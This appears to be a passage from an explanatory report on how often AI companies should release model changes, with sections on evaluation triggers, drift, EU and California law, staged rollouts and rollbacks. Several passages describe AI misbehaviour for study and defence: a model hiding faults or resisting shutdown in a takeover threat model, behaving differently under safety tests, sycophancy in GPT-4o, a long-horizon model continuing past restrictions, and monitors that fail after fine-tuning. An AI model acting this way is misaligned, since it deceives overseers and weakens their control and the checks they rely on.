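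The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people can respond faster than the systems change. Average progress is a poor guide to that, because small gains can add up to a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, a model that succeeds at each step of a 20-step cyberattack 80 percent of the time completes the whole attack about 1 percent of the time. Raising its success rate at each step to 95 percent increases that to about 36 percent.

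A developer could also study intermediate systems privately, so their existence alone does not justify releasing them to the public. OpenAI's argument depends on the further claim that public use reveals things that private testing misses. This is plausible, because millions of users try things that a few hundred testers would never think of. But the more a developer relies on users to find problems, the more of the resulting harm falls on users and on other people who never agreed to take part.

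### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI used its own history to support the case. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, but released only a partial version because of concerns about misuse. It released the whole model months later. In its 2025 post, OpenAI attributed this caution to a belief that AI would advance in sudden jumps, which would justify treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

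Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was involved in the GPT-2 release, disputed that account. He said that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons along the way, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had nothing to do with expecting a jump. Nolan reports that Brundage worried more that the post placed the burden of proof on people who wanted to delay a release. In his view, the company would "just keep shipping" unless they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

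Brundage's point about the burden of proof doesn't depend on who is right about 2019. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but that is weak evidence about whether the caution was reasonable. If a company delays every model that has a 10 percent chance of causing serious harm, about nine in ten of its delays will later look unnecessary. Someone who judges the policy by those cases will conclude it was too cautious, even if the tenth delay prevented a disaster.

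Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer makes frequent releases with minor changes between them. He doubted that the changes between OpenAI's systems would always be minor. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, objected that gradual release can expose the public to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them. Both objections leave room for iterative deployment, but they imply that before relying on experience with the previous model, a developer should show that the new one differs little from it.

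Frequent releases can also leave too little time to learn from each one. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted an average of 103 days between OpenAI's flagship models in 2024, 52 in 2025 and 35 in the first half of 2026. For Anthropic, the averages were 116, 55 and 29. These counts may be only approximate, because they come from one blogger, who also wrongly says that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025. But if the 2026 averages are about right, a researcher who needs three months to study how people use a model will finish after the same company has released two newer flagship models.

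### When insiders have the better model

A company that delays a public release may keep using the model internally. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post written around June 2026, argues that delays can therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February and had still not released it to the public about four months later. During that time, its employees had access to a more capable model than almost everyone else.

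The post is mainly concerned with AI systems that take over AI research and build their own successors. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company starts using a model internally to do AI research, before the public has it.
2. The model helps build a more capable successor, and so has a large influence on the successor's goals.
3. If the first model has harmful goals, or secretly serves a small group of people, its successor may have the same fault.
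4. By the time the company tests the successor for public release, it may be able to hide the fault or resist attempts to stop it.

On this view, a check just before public release comes too late. Delaying release also leaves outsiders knowing less about what AI can do, concentrates power, and lets fewer independent researchers use the best models to study safety or defend against attacks. The post recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use.

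Its author acknowledges several drawbacks. Public release could help criminals and other malicious users in the short term, and a delay would give defenders time to prepare. Competitors could use a released model to speed up their own research, which the author considers perhaps the biggest drawback. Delaying public release might also be a useful first step towards delaying internal use. The author describes the post as less polished than usual and says their view could easily change.

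The argument is strongest for models that can do most AI research by themselves. For a model that only helps researchers write code, it is less clear that internal use would determine the goals of its successor. Early public release is also not necessarily the best remedy for a gap between insiders and everyone else. A company could instead apply the same tests before internal use as before public release, or let outside researchers examine the model while it is still internal. The author thinks that limited outside access would miss most of the benefits of a public release, but calls this a guess.

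### What a large release makes possible

An occasional large release gives testers a fixed version to study for weeks. They can repeat each other's experiments and know that they are all discussing the same system. If the model, prompt and filters keep changing during those weeks, the results describe a mixture of systems, some of which no longer exist.

Expensive tests also favour larger batches. Suppose that each change costs Wexcombe $10 in delayed benefits and extra time spent tracing faults for every other change it has to wait for. If testing and deploying a release costs a fixed amount F, the cheapest batch size is √(F/5). Wexcombe should therefore release each change by itself if it uses automated tests that cost $5, but bundle 100 changes if it needs an expert evaluation that costs $50,000. Making tests cheaper thus encourages frequent releases more than a manager's order does.

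A large release also gives companies and regulators a clear point at which to block it. Anthropic could withhold Mythos because it was a distinct, named model. The US government could likewise put export controls on Claude Fable and restrict the public release of GPT-5.6, both of which *Beware delaying public deployment* lists as examples of delay. A regulator would find it much harder to block a stream of 400 changes a day.

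Through frequent small releases, a company can gradually accept a change it would have rejected all at once. Suppose Wexcombe allows any change to its safety filter that raises the share of dangerous requests it misses by no more than 0.1 percentage points. After 50 such changes, the filter could miss 7 percent of dangerous requests instead of 2 percent, without anyone breaking the rule. Comparing each new version with the last major release, as well as the previous version, would expose the drift.

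A known release date gives outsiders time to prepare. If a new model is very good at finding security flaws, for example, maintainers of widely used software can look for those flaws before attackers have the model. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that keeping public models well behind the most capable internal ones might be the best defence against misuse for a while. But it warns that this takes discipline and costs a great deal, and that society would be badly prepared if a much more capable model suddenly became public.

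Large releases might also relieve competitive pressure. When rivals release a new model every month, a company that stops for two months to fix a safety problem falls two models behind. Segreto argues that any company that slows down will quickly lose revenue to its competitors. If the whole industry released major models once a year, a two-month delay would matter less. But one company can't set that schedule for the whole industry, and agreeing on it with rivals could raise competition-law problems.

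Large releases also create pressure. Missing an annual release means waiting another year, so a team has a strong reason to include work that isn't ready. With daily releases, it can wait until the next day. Which schedule creates less pressure therefore depends on whether the main pressure comes from rival companies or from an internal deadline.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

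The engineering case for small releases depends on dividing work into small pieces, which is usually possible with code but not with a training run. If 100 of Wexcombe's training-code changes go into a run and the model comes out with a fault, engineers again have 100 possible causes to check. Finding the cause by repeatedly halving the list could take up to seven more runs. Smaller trial runs cost much less, but they won't catch a fault that appears only at full scale.

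Companies have some choice about how much to change in each release. Segreto attributes part of the recent increase in model releases to developers switching from annual flagships to smaller, more frequent updates. But a company that updates a model every month still has to test each update before it can call the change minor.

The engineering case also assumes that the company can undo a mistake. In the example of 100 changes, releasing them one at a time didn't reduce the expected number of faults. It only made them easier to trace and undo. That helps a great deal if a fault puts a button in the wrong place, but much less if it lets the chatbot explain how to make a biological weapon, because one answer to the wrong person may be enough. Wexcombe handles about 7,000 conversations in ten minutes, so even a very fast fix could come too late.

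A company also can't recall model weights it has published for anyone to download. People may keep copies, alter them and remove their safeguards. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can still withdraw it, but can't take back what users have already learned from it.

Finally, the 100-change example gives every change the same chance of failure and leaves out how much damage each failure would do. Size is as poor a guide to risk here as it is in code review, so a company that decides how careful to be by batch size alone will be too strict with documentation changes and too lax with changes to the system prompt.

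### Matching the cadence to the change

A company doesn't have to choose one cadence for everything. It can ask how soon a fault would show, whether it could undo the damage and how much a proper test costs. Wexcombe might arrive at these rules:

| Change | When to put it into use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, menus and ordinary application code | As soon as it passes its checks | Faults usually show quickly, and the company can undo them |
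| System prompt and safety filter | In small bundles, spaced far enough apart to see the effects | One change can affect every conversation |
| Emergency repair that restores a safety filter | At once, with a full review afterwards | Waiting prolongs the harm |
| Training code | Merge it as it becomes ready, then freeze it before a large run | Repeating the run is very expensive |
| Further training of an existing model | As a separate version, after comparison with the last major release | A short training run can still have unexpected effects |
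| New model from a large run | As a discrete release, with one decision before internal use and another before public use | The step may be large, and harm can begin inside the company |
| Model weights for anyone to download | As a discrete release, after long experience with the model on the company's own servers | The company cannot recall them |

Some products need two of these cadences at once. Wexcombe could deploy the code for a new feature in small pieces, keep it off behind a flag, and turn on the finished feature on an announced date. Engineers would then find most ordinary faults early, and testers would still have a fixed version to examine before users saw it.

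How often to release prompt and filter changes depends on how long their effects take to appear. If Wexcombe usually needs two hours to notice a fault in its safety filter, it can fit four filter releases into an eight-hour day. If the filter team makes ten changes a day, releasing each as soon as it is ready would leave two or three possible causes whenever a fault appeared, and more changes would go out while engineers investigated. Grouping the changes into four releases of two or three would leave just as many possible causes, but the company could check each release before making the next.

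## Deciding which changes need new safety tests

Checks on a release can range from ten minutes of automated tests to a full safety evaluation, in which specialists spend several weeks trying to get the model to help with, say, a cyberattack. Full evaluations cost too much to repeat for every change. If each one cost $50,000, evaluating all 400 of Wexcombe's daily changes would cost $20 million a day. Evaluating only the 50 riskiest would still cost $2.5 million a day, and if each evaluation took two working weeks, 500 would be under way at any time.

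Evaluating only named versions instead would take less work. But if Wexcombe names a new model every three months, its engineers make about 3,250 changes to filters, prompts, access rules and training code between evaluations. Most are presumably harmless, but Wexcombe can't tell from the last evaluation which ones aren't.

### What changes between named versions

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article by the civil society group The Future Society, gives some idea of how much can change between named versions. OECD.AI, the OECD's website on AI policy, published it with a note that the views are not necessarily the OECD's. The researchers collected 143 changelogs (developers' public notes on their updates) from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. They sorted the updates into eight types and matched each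 type to the sources of "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

In one study, 61.1 percent of updates could increase systemic risk by adding features, improving abilities or reaching more users, while only 4.8 percent focused on safety and security. On average, updated models were 10.2 percent more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3 percent more accurate on mathematical reasoning than at their first release.

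The 61.1 percent is a judgement about types of update, and does not mean that most updates did harm. Neither percentage matches a whole number of updates out of 143, so the researchers probably counted something else, such as separate items within a changelog. The 4.8 percent may understate the companies' safety work, because developers have little reason to announce that they have repaired a filter and may not want attackers to know. It is also unclear whether the gains in accuracy are relative or in percentage points. A model that began at 50 percent on the graduate-level questions would reach about 55 percent in the first case and about 60 percent in the second. Either way, tests for dangerous abilities at first release were run on weaker models than the ones people later used.

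The Future Society proposes to match the amount of checking to the kind of update:

- An update that expands a model's abilities, adds a feature or brings the model to a new platform should trigger a comprehensive risk assessment. The examples include longer answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's chatbot and the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones.
- A minor performance improvement or an update to developer tools could get a simplified assessment, or none.
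- Developers should get encouragement to release updates that improve safety.

Proportional oversight is a sensible principle, but these categories need refining. A comprehensive assessment seems excessive for putting an existing chatbot on another phone. The exemption for minor improvements is riskier, because a developer has to apply it before knowing what the update does. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model so flattering that it told a user who had stopped taking medication, "I am so proud of you". Before its release, that update could easily have been classed as a minor improvement. The researchers acknowledge this risk, warning that large jumps in ability could be labelled minor and exempted.

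### A short test for every change, a full evaluation for some

A company can guard against wrong labels by also testing what each change does. At Wexcombe, the procedure might run as follows:

1. The program that already sorts changes for code review classifies the change.
2. Every change, whatever its class, goes through a short fixed set of safety tests. Wexcombe uses its 500 dangerous requests and 200 harmless ones. For 400 changes that comes to 280,000 answers a day, which is affordable for a company that handles a million conversations.
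3. Software compares the scores with those of the last version that went through a full evaluation.
4. If the class or the scores meet any of five triggers, the change waits for a full evaluation. A version that passes becomes the new point of comparison.

| Trigger | Wexcombe's rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | A score on any test of ability rises by 10 percent | Extra training makes the model better at finding security flaws |
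| New tools or access | Always | The chatbot can now send email |
| Weakened safeguard | A safety score falls by 5 percent, or someone removes a safeguard | A new group of users bypasses the filter |
| Elapsed time | Six months | Attackers have found new ways to phrase requests |
| Accumulated change | 1,000 changes of the riskiest kinds | Four weeks of ordinary work on prompts and filters |

The time limit matters most for an old model that nobody changes any more. Its weights stay the same, but outsiders learn new techniques and evaluators develop better tests. With 50 of the riskiest changes a day, the limit on accumulated change alone would trigger about 13 full evaluations a year, at a total cost of $650,000. Some of these evaluations could be narrower. Adding an email tool calls for tests of fraud and of hidden instructions in messages, but probably not for another month of testing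 with biologists. Extra training can affect any ability, so it requires the full set of tests.

The short test will catch a filter that has stopped working, but not a slow decline. A filter that misses 2 percent of dangerous requests will miss 10 of the 500 on average, and chance will often make that 7 or 13. A change that raises the true miss rate by 0.1 percentage points adds an average of half a missed request, which that variation would hide. Engineers who know the questions may also adjust a change until it passes, so Wexcombe should keep a second set that they can't see.

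Deciding what counts as new access is difficult. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* criticizes OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.4 Pro, an expensive model for complex tasks, with results for its abilities but none for its safety. A commenter on the post thought that the Pro models had the same weights as the ordinary ones, plus software that produces several lines of reasoning and selects the best. The commenter believed that OpenAI considers such software safe whenever the underlying model is safe. OpenAI had written of an earlier model, o3-pro, that "full safety details can be found in the o3 system card", the company's published account of o3 and its tests.

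This reasoning holds only if the testers gave the underlying model similar help. If a model completes a dangerous task in 10 percent of attempts, software that runs ten independent attempts and always recognises a success raises the rate to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, without changing the weights. An evaluation that allowed one attempt per task would have measured only the 10 percent rate. For Wexcombe, a large increase in the computing power a model may use on each answer should therefore count as new access.

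### Comparing with the last full evaluation

Small losses can add up in a model just as they can in a safety filter. Suppose Wexcombe's model scores 90 on a safety test, and the company blocks any update that lowers the score by more than 5 percent. It then makes ten updates, each of which lowers the previous version's score by 2 percent. If the company compares each version only with the one before it, all ten updates pass. Together they reduce the score to 90 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 73.5, a loss of about 18 percent.

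Each update must be compared with the last fully evaluated version. If Wexcombe had done this, it would have stopped much sooner. The loss from that version was 2 percent after one update, 4 percent after two and 5.9 percent after three, so the third update would have triggered a full evaluation.

Choosing the right reference doesn't fully solve the problem, because passing the evaluation resets the reference. If the evaluators accept the third update's score of 84.7, the next two updates can again pass without an evaluation. After three such rounds the score is down by 17 percent, this time with the evaluators' agreement. The company also needs a minimum score that resets can't lower. With a minimum of 85, the third update would not go into use.

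An average can hide a decline too. If a safety score covers five subjects, a fall of 20 points on weapons and a rise of five on each of the others leave the average unchanged. Wexcombe should apply its limits to each subject separately. It should also keep the old version in working order, with every component identified, so that evaluators who later write a better test can run it on both versions.

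### Agreeing on changes in advance

A team that wants to release an update is badly placed to set these limits itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, lets manufacturers settle such questions beforehand. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that a manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan can make changes the FDA has already approved without seeking a separate authorisation for each significant one. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), such plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

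The FDA recommends that a predetermined change control plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The agency reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device.

A hypothetical program might look for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new makes of scanner. Each new version would have to find at least 95 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of 2,000 scans and raise few false alarms. The plan would also describe what could happen to patients if the retraining went wrong. The manufacturer could release every version that met these terms. If it wanted the program to look for tumours as well, it would have to go back to the FDA.

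For general-purpose models, the most useful part of this arrangement is that the manufacturer commits to a test and a passing score before it knows the result. A team that chooses the passing score after the test, with a launch days away, is likely to decide that the score it got is good enough. Wexcombe could write such a plan for its safety filter. The filter team could then retrain the filter on new examples as often as it liked, as long as no score fell below the agreed limit. The plan would not cover changes to what the chatbot can do.

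A plan for the model itself would be much weaker. A stroke detector does one job and doctors can check its answers, but a chatbot has countless uses, and further training on medical questions might make it more likely to discuss poisons. The plan can only require tests for side effects that somebody thought of. Describing the likely impact of a large training run in advance would be partly guesswork, because nobody can reliably predict which new abilities will appear. Some users will also spend hours trying to get round a chatbot's safeguards, while patients rarely try to fool a scanner.

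The FDA's authority is also hard to replicate, because a company that approves its own plan can rewrite it the week before a launch. If Wexcombe gave an outside evaluator a dated copy of its plan, the evaluator could at least see that the limits had changed, though it couldn't stop the release.

### When the law counts a changed model as new

Legislators need a similar rule because they have to define which changes bring new duties. The EU avoids much of the difficulty by treating a developer's later work as part of the same model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first run that builds its general abilities, and includes anything the developer then does to the model, before or after release. If Wexcombe fine-tuned one model for two years and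 sold it under four names, it would still be one model in the Commission's view.

EU law presumes that the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, pose systemic risk. The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's lifecycle, even when an update is too small to create a new model. The Commission suggests that developers combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

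The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, has a similar structure. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code* describes lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points and full risk assessments before the model goes on the market and before the developer updates its report on the model. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also accept that they should keep assessing whether their safeguards work. Developers have considerable freedom to decide how much change requires action. The Commission asks for measures that are "effective, adequate, and proportionate", a standard that someone must turn into numbers before engineers can program it into a release system.

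The Commission applies a different test if an outside company modifies the model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the company may become the provider of a separate model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission judges this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents this figure more like a fixed threshold, and adds that the new provider need only document its own modification. If the company can't determine or estimate the original model's training compute, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* gives a substitute threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk.

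Compute is easy to count but a poor measure of danger. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold. The broader test of significant change could still cover that case if the Commission applied it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

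California leaves more of the decision to the developer. Its law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and National Law Review reports that the most demanding duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, a developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Each large developer must also publish a framework that explains how it decides when a modification is substantial.

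Two companies could therefore make the same change and only one would have to produce a report. This arrangement has some merit because developers know their systems better than legislators do, and a fixed number would soon be out of date. A company also can't ignore its published criterion, because the law forbids false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. But the law gives companies an incentive to choose a criterion that few of their updates will meet. Anthropic announced its framework in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), where it also called for a federal law requiring developers to update their system cards after substantial modifications. Congress would then also have to decide how to define "substantial".

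Wexcombe's ten updates show why the wording matters. In the EU, they would all fall within one lifecycle if the model were large enough, and a developer that assessed its risks properly should notice the cumulative loss. In California, a company whose framework required it to compare each version only with the previous one might make all ten updates without publishing a report. Requiring the company to compare each version with the last one it had reported on would prevent this.

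### Models that learn from their users

All these rules and tests are based on the assumption that a version stays the same between its evaluation and its use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) discusses continual learning, in which a model's weights would change as people used it. At present, a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates the frozen version and deploys it. A chatbot that remembers a user's name looks it up in stored text, and its weights don't change. The article imagines a coding assistant that adjusts its weights whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, programmers would be using a model that nobody had evaluated.

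The assistant could drift in several ways without anyone attacking it. It might learn how to break into computers from security researchers who discuss the methods for good reasons. It might learn that people who object to a refusal are usually legitimate users, and refuse less. Or it might learn to recognise the formal style of safety tests and behave more cautiously in them than elsewhere. Neural networks also tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn, and what a model has learned about refusing harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else.

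If a model keeps learning while in use, testing it more often might make it better at passing the tests without making it safer, according to the article. A developer can avoid this by copying the weights every night, turning off learning in the copy and testing that. If users only get the latest copy that has passed, the developer again has a fixed model to test, and updates reach users after a short delay. One night is enough time for the short test set but not for specialist testing that takes weeks. Outside evaluators who reach the model only through the public service can't make such a copy. If the model learned separately from each user, the company would have to test a different model for every user.

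The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists further replies, none of which it regards as fully developed:

- Developers could set drift bounds, which require a new evaluation once the model has moved too far from its evaluated state. If Wexcombe's model lost 0.1 percent of its safety score each day, it would cross a 5 percent limit on day 52, so the evaluation would in effect have an expiry date. The bound should measure behaviour, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on what a model does.
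- Logs of what the model learned would help investigators trace a fault, but only after it had appeared.
- Developers could keep safety behaviour in a stable part of the model and let only another part learn. This would prevent much of the drift, but it requires a new design, since current models have no such division.
- Regulators could replace one-time approval with continuous certification, and watch the model's behaviour as it changed. They would need permanent access and enough staff to act on what they saw.

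The author puts more hope in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, software could check after every batch of learning that those features were still intact, perhaps before the model's behaviour got worse. The author concedes that current methods were built for models that don't change. PulseAugur's *AI Safety Monitors Show Fragility After Model Updates, Study Finds* briefly summarises an experiment in which monitors that read a model's internal activity often became unreliable after fine-tuning, though the researchers could predict which monitors most needed a new check. If the summary is accurate, it supports Carlucci and colleagues' concern that a new model can make its existing monitor outdated.

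Continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models when the article appeared in January 2026, and its author thought it was still fairly far off. The European Commission expects developers to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, so the article seems too harsh in naming the EU's AI Act among the rules that depend on a clear line between development and use. The criticism better fits California's law, which requires a report when a company deploys a substantially modified version of a model. A model that changes a little with every conversation has no obvious point at which that happens, so its developer would have to create one, for example by declaring a new version whenever the model reached its drift bound.

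## Releasing in stages and reversing a bad change

Even a full evaluation misses some faults, which appear only when ordinary people use the new version. A company can limit the damage with a staged rollout, which gives a change to a small share of users first and widens access as results come in. It also needs a way to restore the old version quickly.

In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report an estimate by the navigation app company Waze that trying new versions on a small part of its traffic can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. An AI company might prevent a smaller share, because monitoring software can easily detect when a navigation app stops responding but may not distinguish a chatbot's dangerous answer from any other.

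### Writing the plan before the launch

Engineers call the first small group the canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. Google's guide *Canarying Releases* recommends comparing the canary with a control group that uses the old version at the same time, so that engineers don't mistake the effects of a public holiday or a big news story for effects of the change.

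Engineers also have to look at each version separately. In Google's example, a faulty version receives 5 percent of the traffic and fails on 20 percent of those requests. The overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which is easy to miss on a graph of the whole service.

Suppose that Wexcombe has given its model some further training, and the new version has passed its tests. The company might fix these terms before anyone uses it:

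| Stage | Who gets the new version | Shortest wait | What stops the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees | One week | One serious fault |
| First public stage | A random 1 percent of users | Three days | One serious fault, or 20 percent more complaints than in the control group |
| Wider access | A random 10 percent | Four days | One serious fault, or 10 percent more complaints |
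| General release | Everyone except a random 1 percent | Two weeks | The same |

A fault counts as serious if it is on a list that the safety staff wrote beforehand, such as recommending a dangerous dose of medicine, and the old version doesn't give the same answer when investigators replay the conversation. The limits on complaints allow for chance. If users complain about one conversation in 100, the first public stage will produce about 300 complaints in three days, and that number will typically vary by about 17 through chance. Sixty extra complaints are therefore a strong sign that something is wrong.

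Adding measures doesn't necessarily make the plan safer. If Wexcombe tracked 12 measures, and each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 46 percent of good releases would set off at least one alarm. Engineers would soon learn to ignore them. Google recommends choosing a few measures, perhaps no more than a dozen, that best reflect problems users would notice.

The plan should also name a release manager who can stop the rollout without anyone else's approval, and a deputy for when she is asleep. Resuming could require both her agreement and a safety reviewer's. Stopping usually needs less caution than continuing because it returns users to a version the company has already accepted. An exception is when the old version has a security hole that the new one fixes.

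According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces in internal training or testing. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A real breach could therefore continue for about an hour even if teams meet both deadlines. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing used to run the models it covers.

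### What one percent of users can reveal

Suppose the new version has a fault that spoils one conversation in 10,000. In the first public stage, it handles 10,000 of Wexcombe's million daily conversations. The chance that the fault spoils none of them is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so there is a 63 percent chance that it appears at least once in a day and a 95 percent chance that it appears within three days. At this stage the fault spoils an average of one conversation a day, compared with 100 a day if everyone had the new version.

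These probabilities hold only if someone recognises the fault when it occurs. If users and monitoring software recognise one case in ten, the chance of catching it on the first day falls to about 10 percent, and Wexcombe needs 30 days to reach 95 percent. Looking more carefully at the conversations it already has would help as much as giving the new version to ten times as many people, without exposing anyone else to the fault.

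Frequent releases leave even less time. With four filter releases a day, Wexcombe has two hours to check each one. In that time, 1 percent of users have about 830 conversations, which gives an 8 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects one in 10,000 conversations. Giving the release to 10 percent of users raises the chance to about 57 percent. Testing several changes at once on overlapping groups would save time but make the results harder to interpret, and Google strongly advises running one canary at a time.

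A stage with no observed faults can also mislead. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported no complications that the true rate was probably not zero. If an event hasn't happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper 95 percent limit on its rate is about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from finding the rate p at which there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no events in n cases. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n.

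After one clean day, Wexcombe can therefore say only that the fault probably affects fewer than three conversations in 10,000. That could still mean 300 spoiled conversations a day after general release. Three clean days lower the limit to 100. To lower the limit to one conversation in a million, the company would need three million clean conversations, which would take 300 days with 1 percent of users but only three with all of them. A very rare fault will therefore usually appear only after general release.

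The rule also depends on a representative sample. Employees testing a chatbot, for example, may ask coding questions all week and never ask how much painkiller to give a child.

### What a rollback can and cannot undo

A rollback restores the earlier code, weights, prompt, settings and filters, if the company has kept them and they still work together. For instance, the old code may be unable to read conversations that the new code saved in a new format. Wexcombe should therefore rehearse the rollback before the first stage. It should also make sure the on-call engineer's emergency access covers it.

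But a rollback can't retrieve private data that the new version has leaked, or code and weights that strangers have downloaded. It also can't recall a sent email, restore a deleted file or reverse a decision that a user made on bad advice. The more a system can do on its own, the more of its mistakes will be ones that a rollback can't undo. Wexcombe could partly compensate by delaying actions that are hard to reverse. If its chatbot can send email, the company could hold each message for an hour during the early stages, so that a rollback could also cancel the messages still waiting. The delay would annoy users with urgent emails, which is a good reason to limit it to those stages.

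### An update that CrowdStrike sent to everyone

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update for Falcon, its software for detecting attacks, and Windows machines began to crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the release at 04:09 UTC and the reversal at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The reversal protected computers that connected afterwards but didn't fix those that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99 percent of the Windows machines running the software to be back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

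CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, first to employees, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the July update was a file of detection rules, which the company classed as configuration data rather than code and sent out without those stages.

The file's type defined 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the last input, so the program had never needed to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the program tried to read the missing input past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The tests had missed the mismatch because they also accepted any value for that input, and the validation software checked the file as if the program would supply all 21 inputs.

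The company trusted the update partly because four earlier sets of rules of this type had caused no trouble, but that was weak evidence. Four clean results are too few for the rule of three, and the exact calculation puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 53 percent with 95 percent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/4)). None of the four had used the faulty input, so even 400 such results would not have tested it.

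A first stage would almost certainly have exposed this fault, because the crashes were obvious and began soon after the file arrived. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of machines, nearly all the others would have escaped. It has since begun releasing such files to one group of machines at a time, with a wait between groups, and customers can choose when and where they receive them. Staging also delays protection against new attacks. For an urgent threat, the company could shorten the stages to an hour or so without skipping them.

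AI companies can easily repeat this mistake with system prompts and filter settings. Wexcombe's staged plan would give little protection if an engineer could send a new prompt to all the company's users at once.

### The GPT-4o signals that OpenAI overruled

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering, on a small share of users before launching it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that automated evaluations generally looked good and that users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

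Users' approval was a particularly poor check on this fault. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model, and the trial used the same kind of rating to judge it. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the trial, and a larger trial would probably have just produced more approval. The testers' doubts were valuable because they came from a different kind of evidence, though OpenAI couldn't quantify them.

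The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. If OpenAI had waited several days before general release, the weekend's evidence might have arrived while most users still had the old version.

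OpenAI said that it would let behaviour problems block a launch even when trials with users look good, and would sometimes add an early test with volunteers. The first promise matters more, because a stopping rule based only on user ratings would have let this update through. It will also be harder to keep, because testers' suspicions will occasionally delay a good model and the people waiting to launch it will remember those delays.

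### Failures that appeared only in use

In 2026 OpenAI gave some staff limited access to a model that could work on a problem unsupervised for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this use revealed failures the company's existing tests had missed. The model sometimes continued past restrictions where earlier models would have given up, and some sequences of steps that each looked acceptable led to a result nobody would have approved.

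OpenAI paused access and made four changes before restoring it:

1. It turned the observed failures into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks.
3. It built a monitor that examines the whole course of a task and can pause it.
4. It gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

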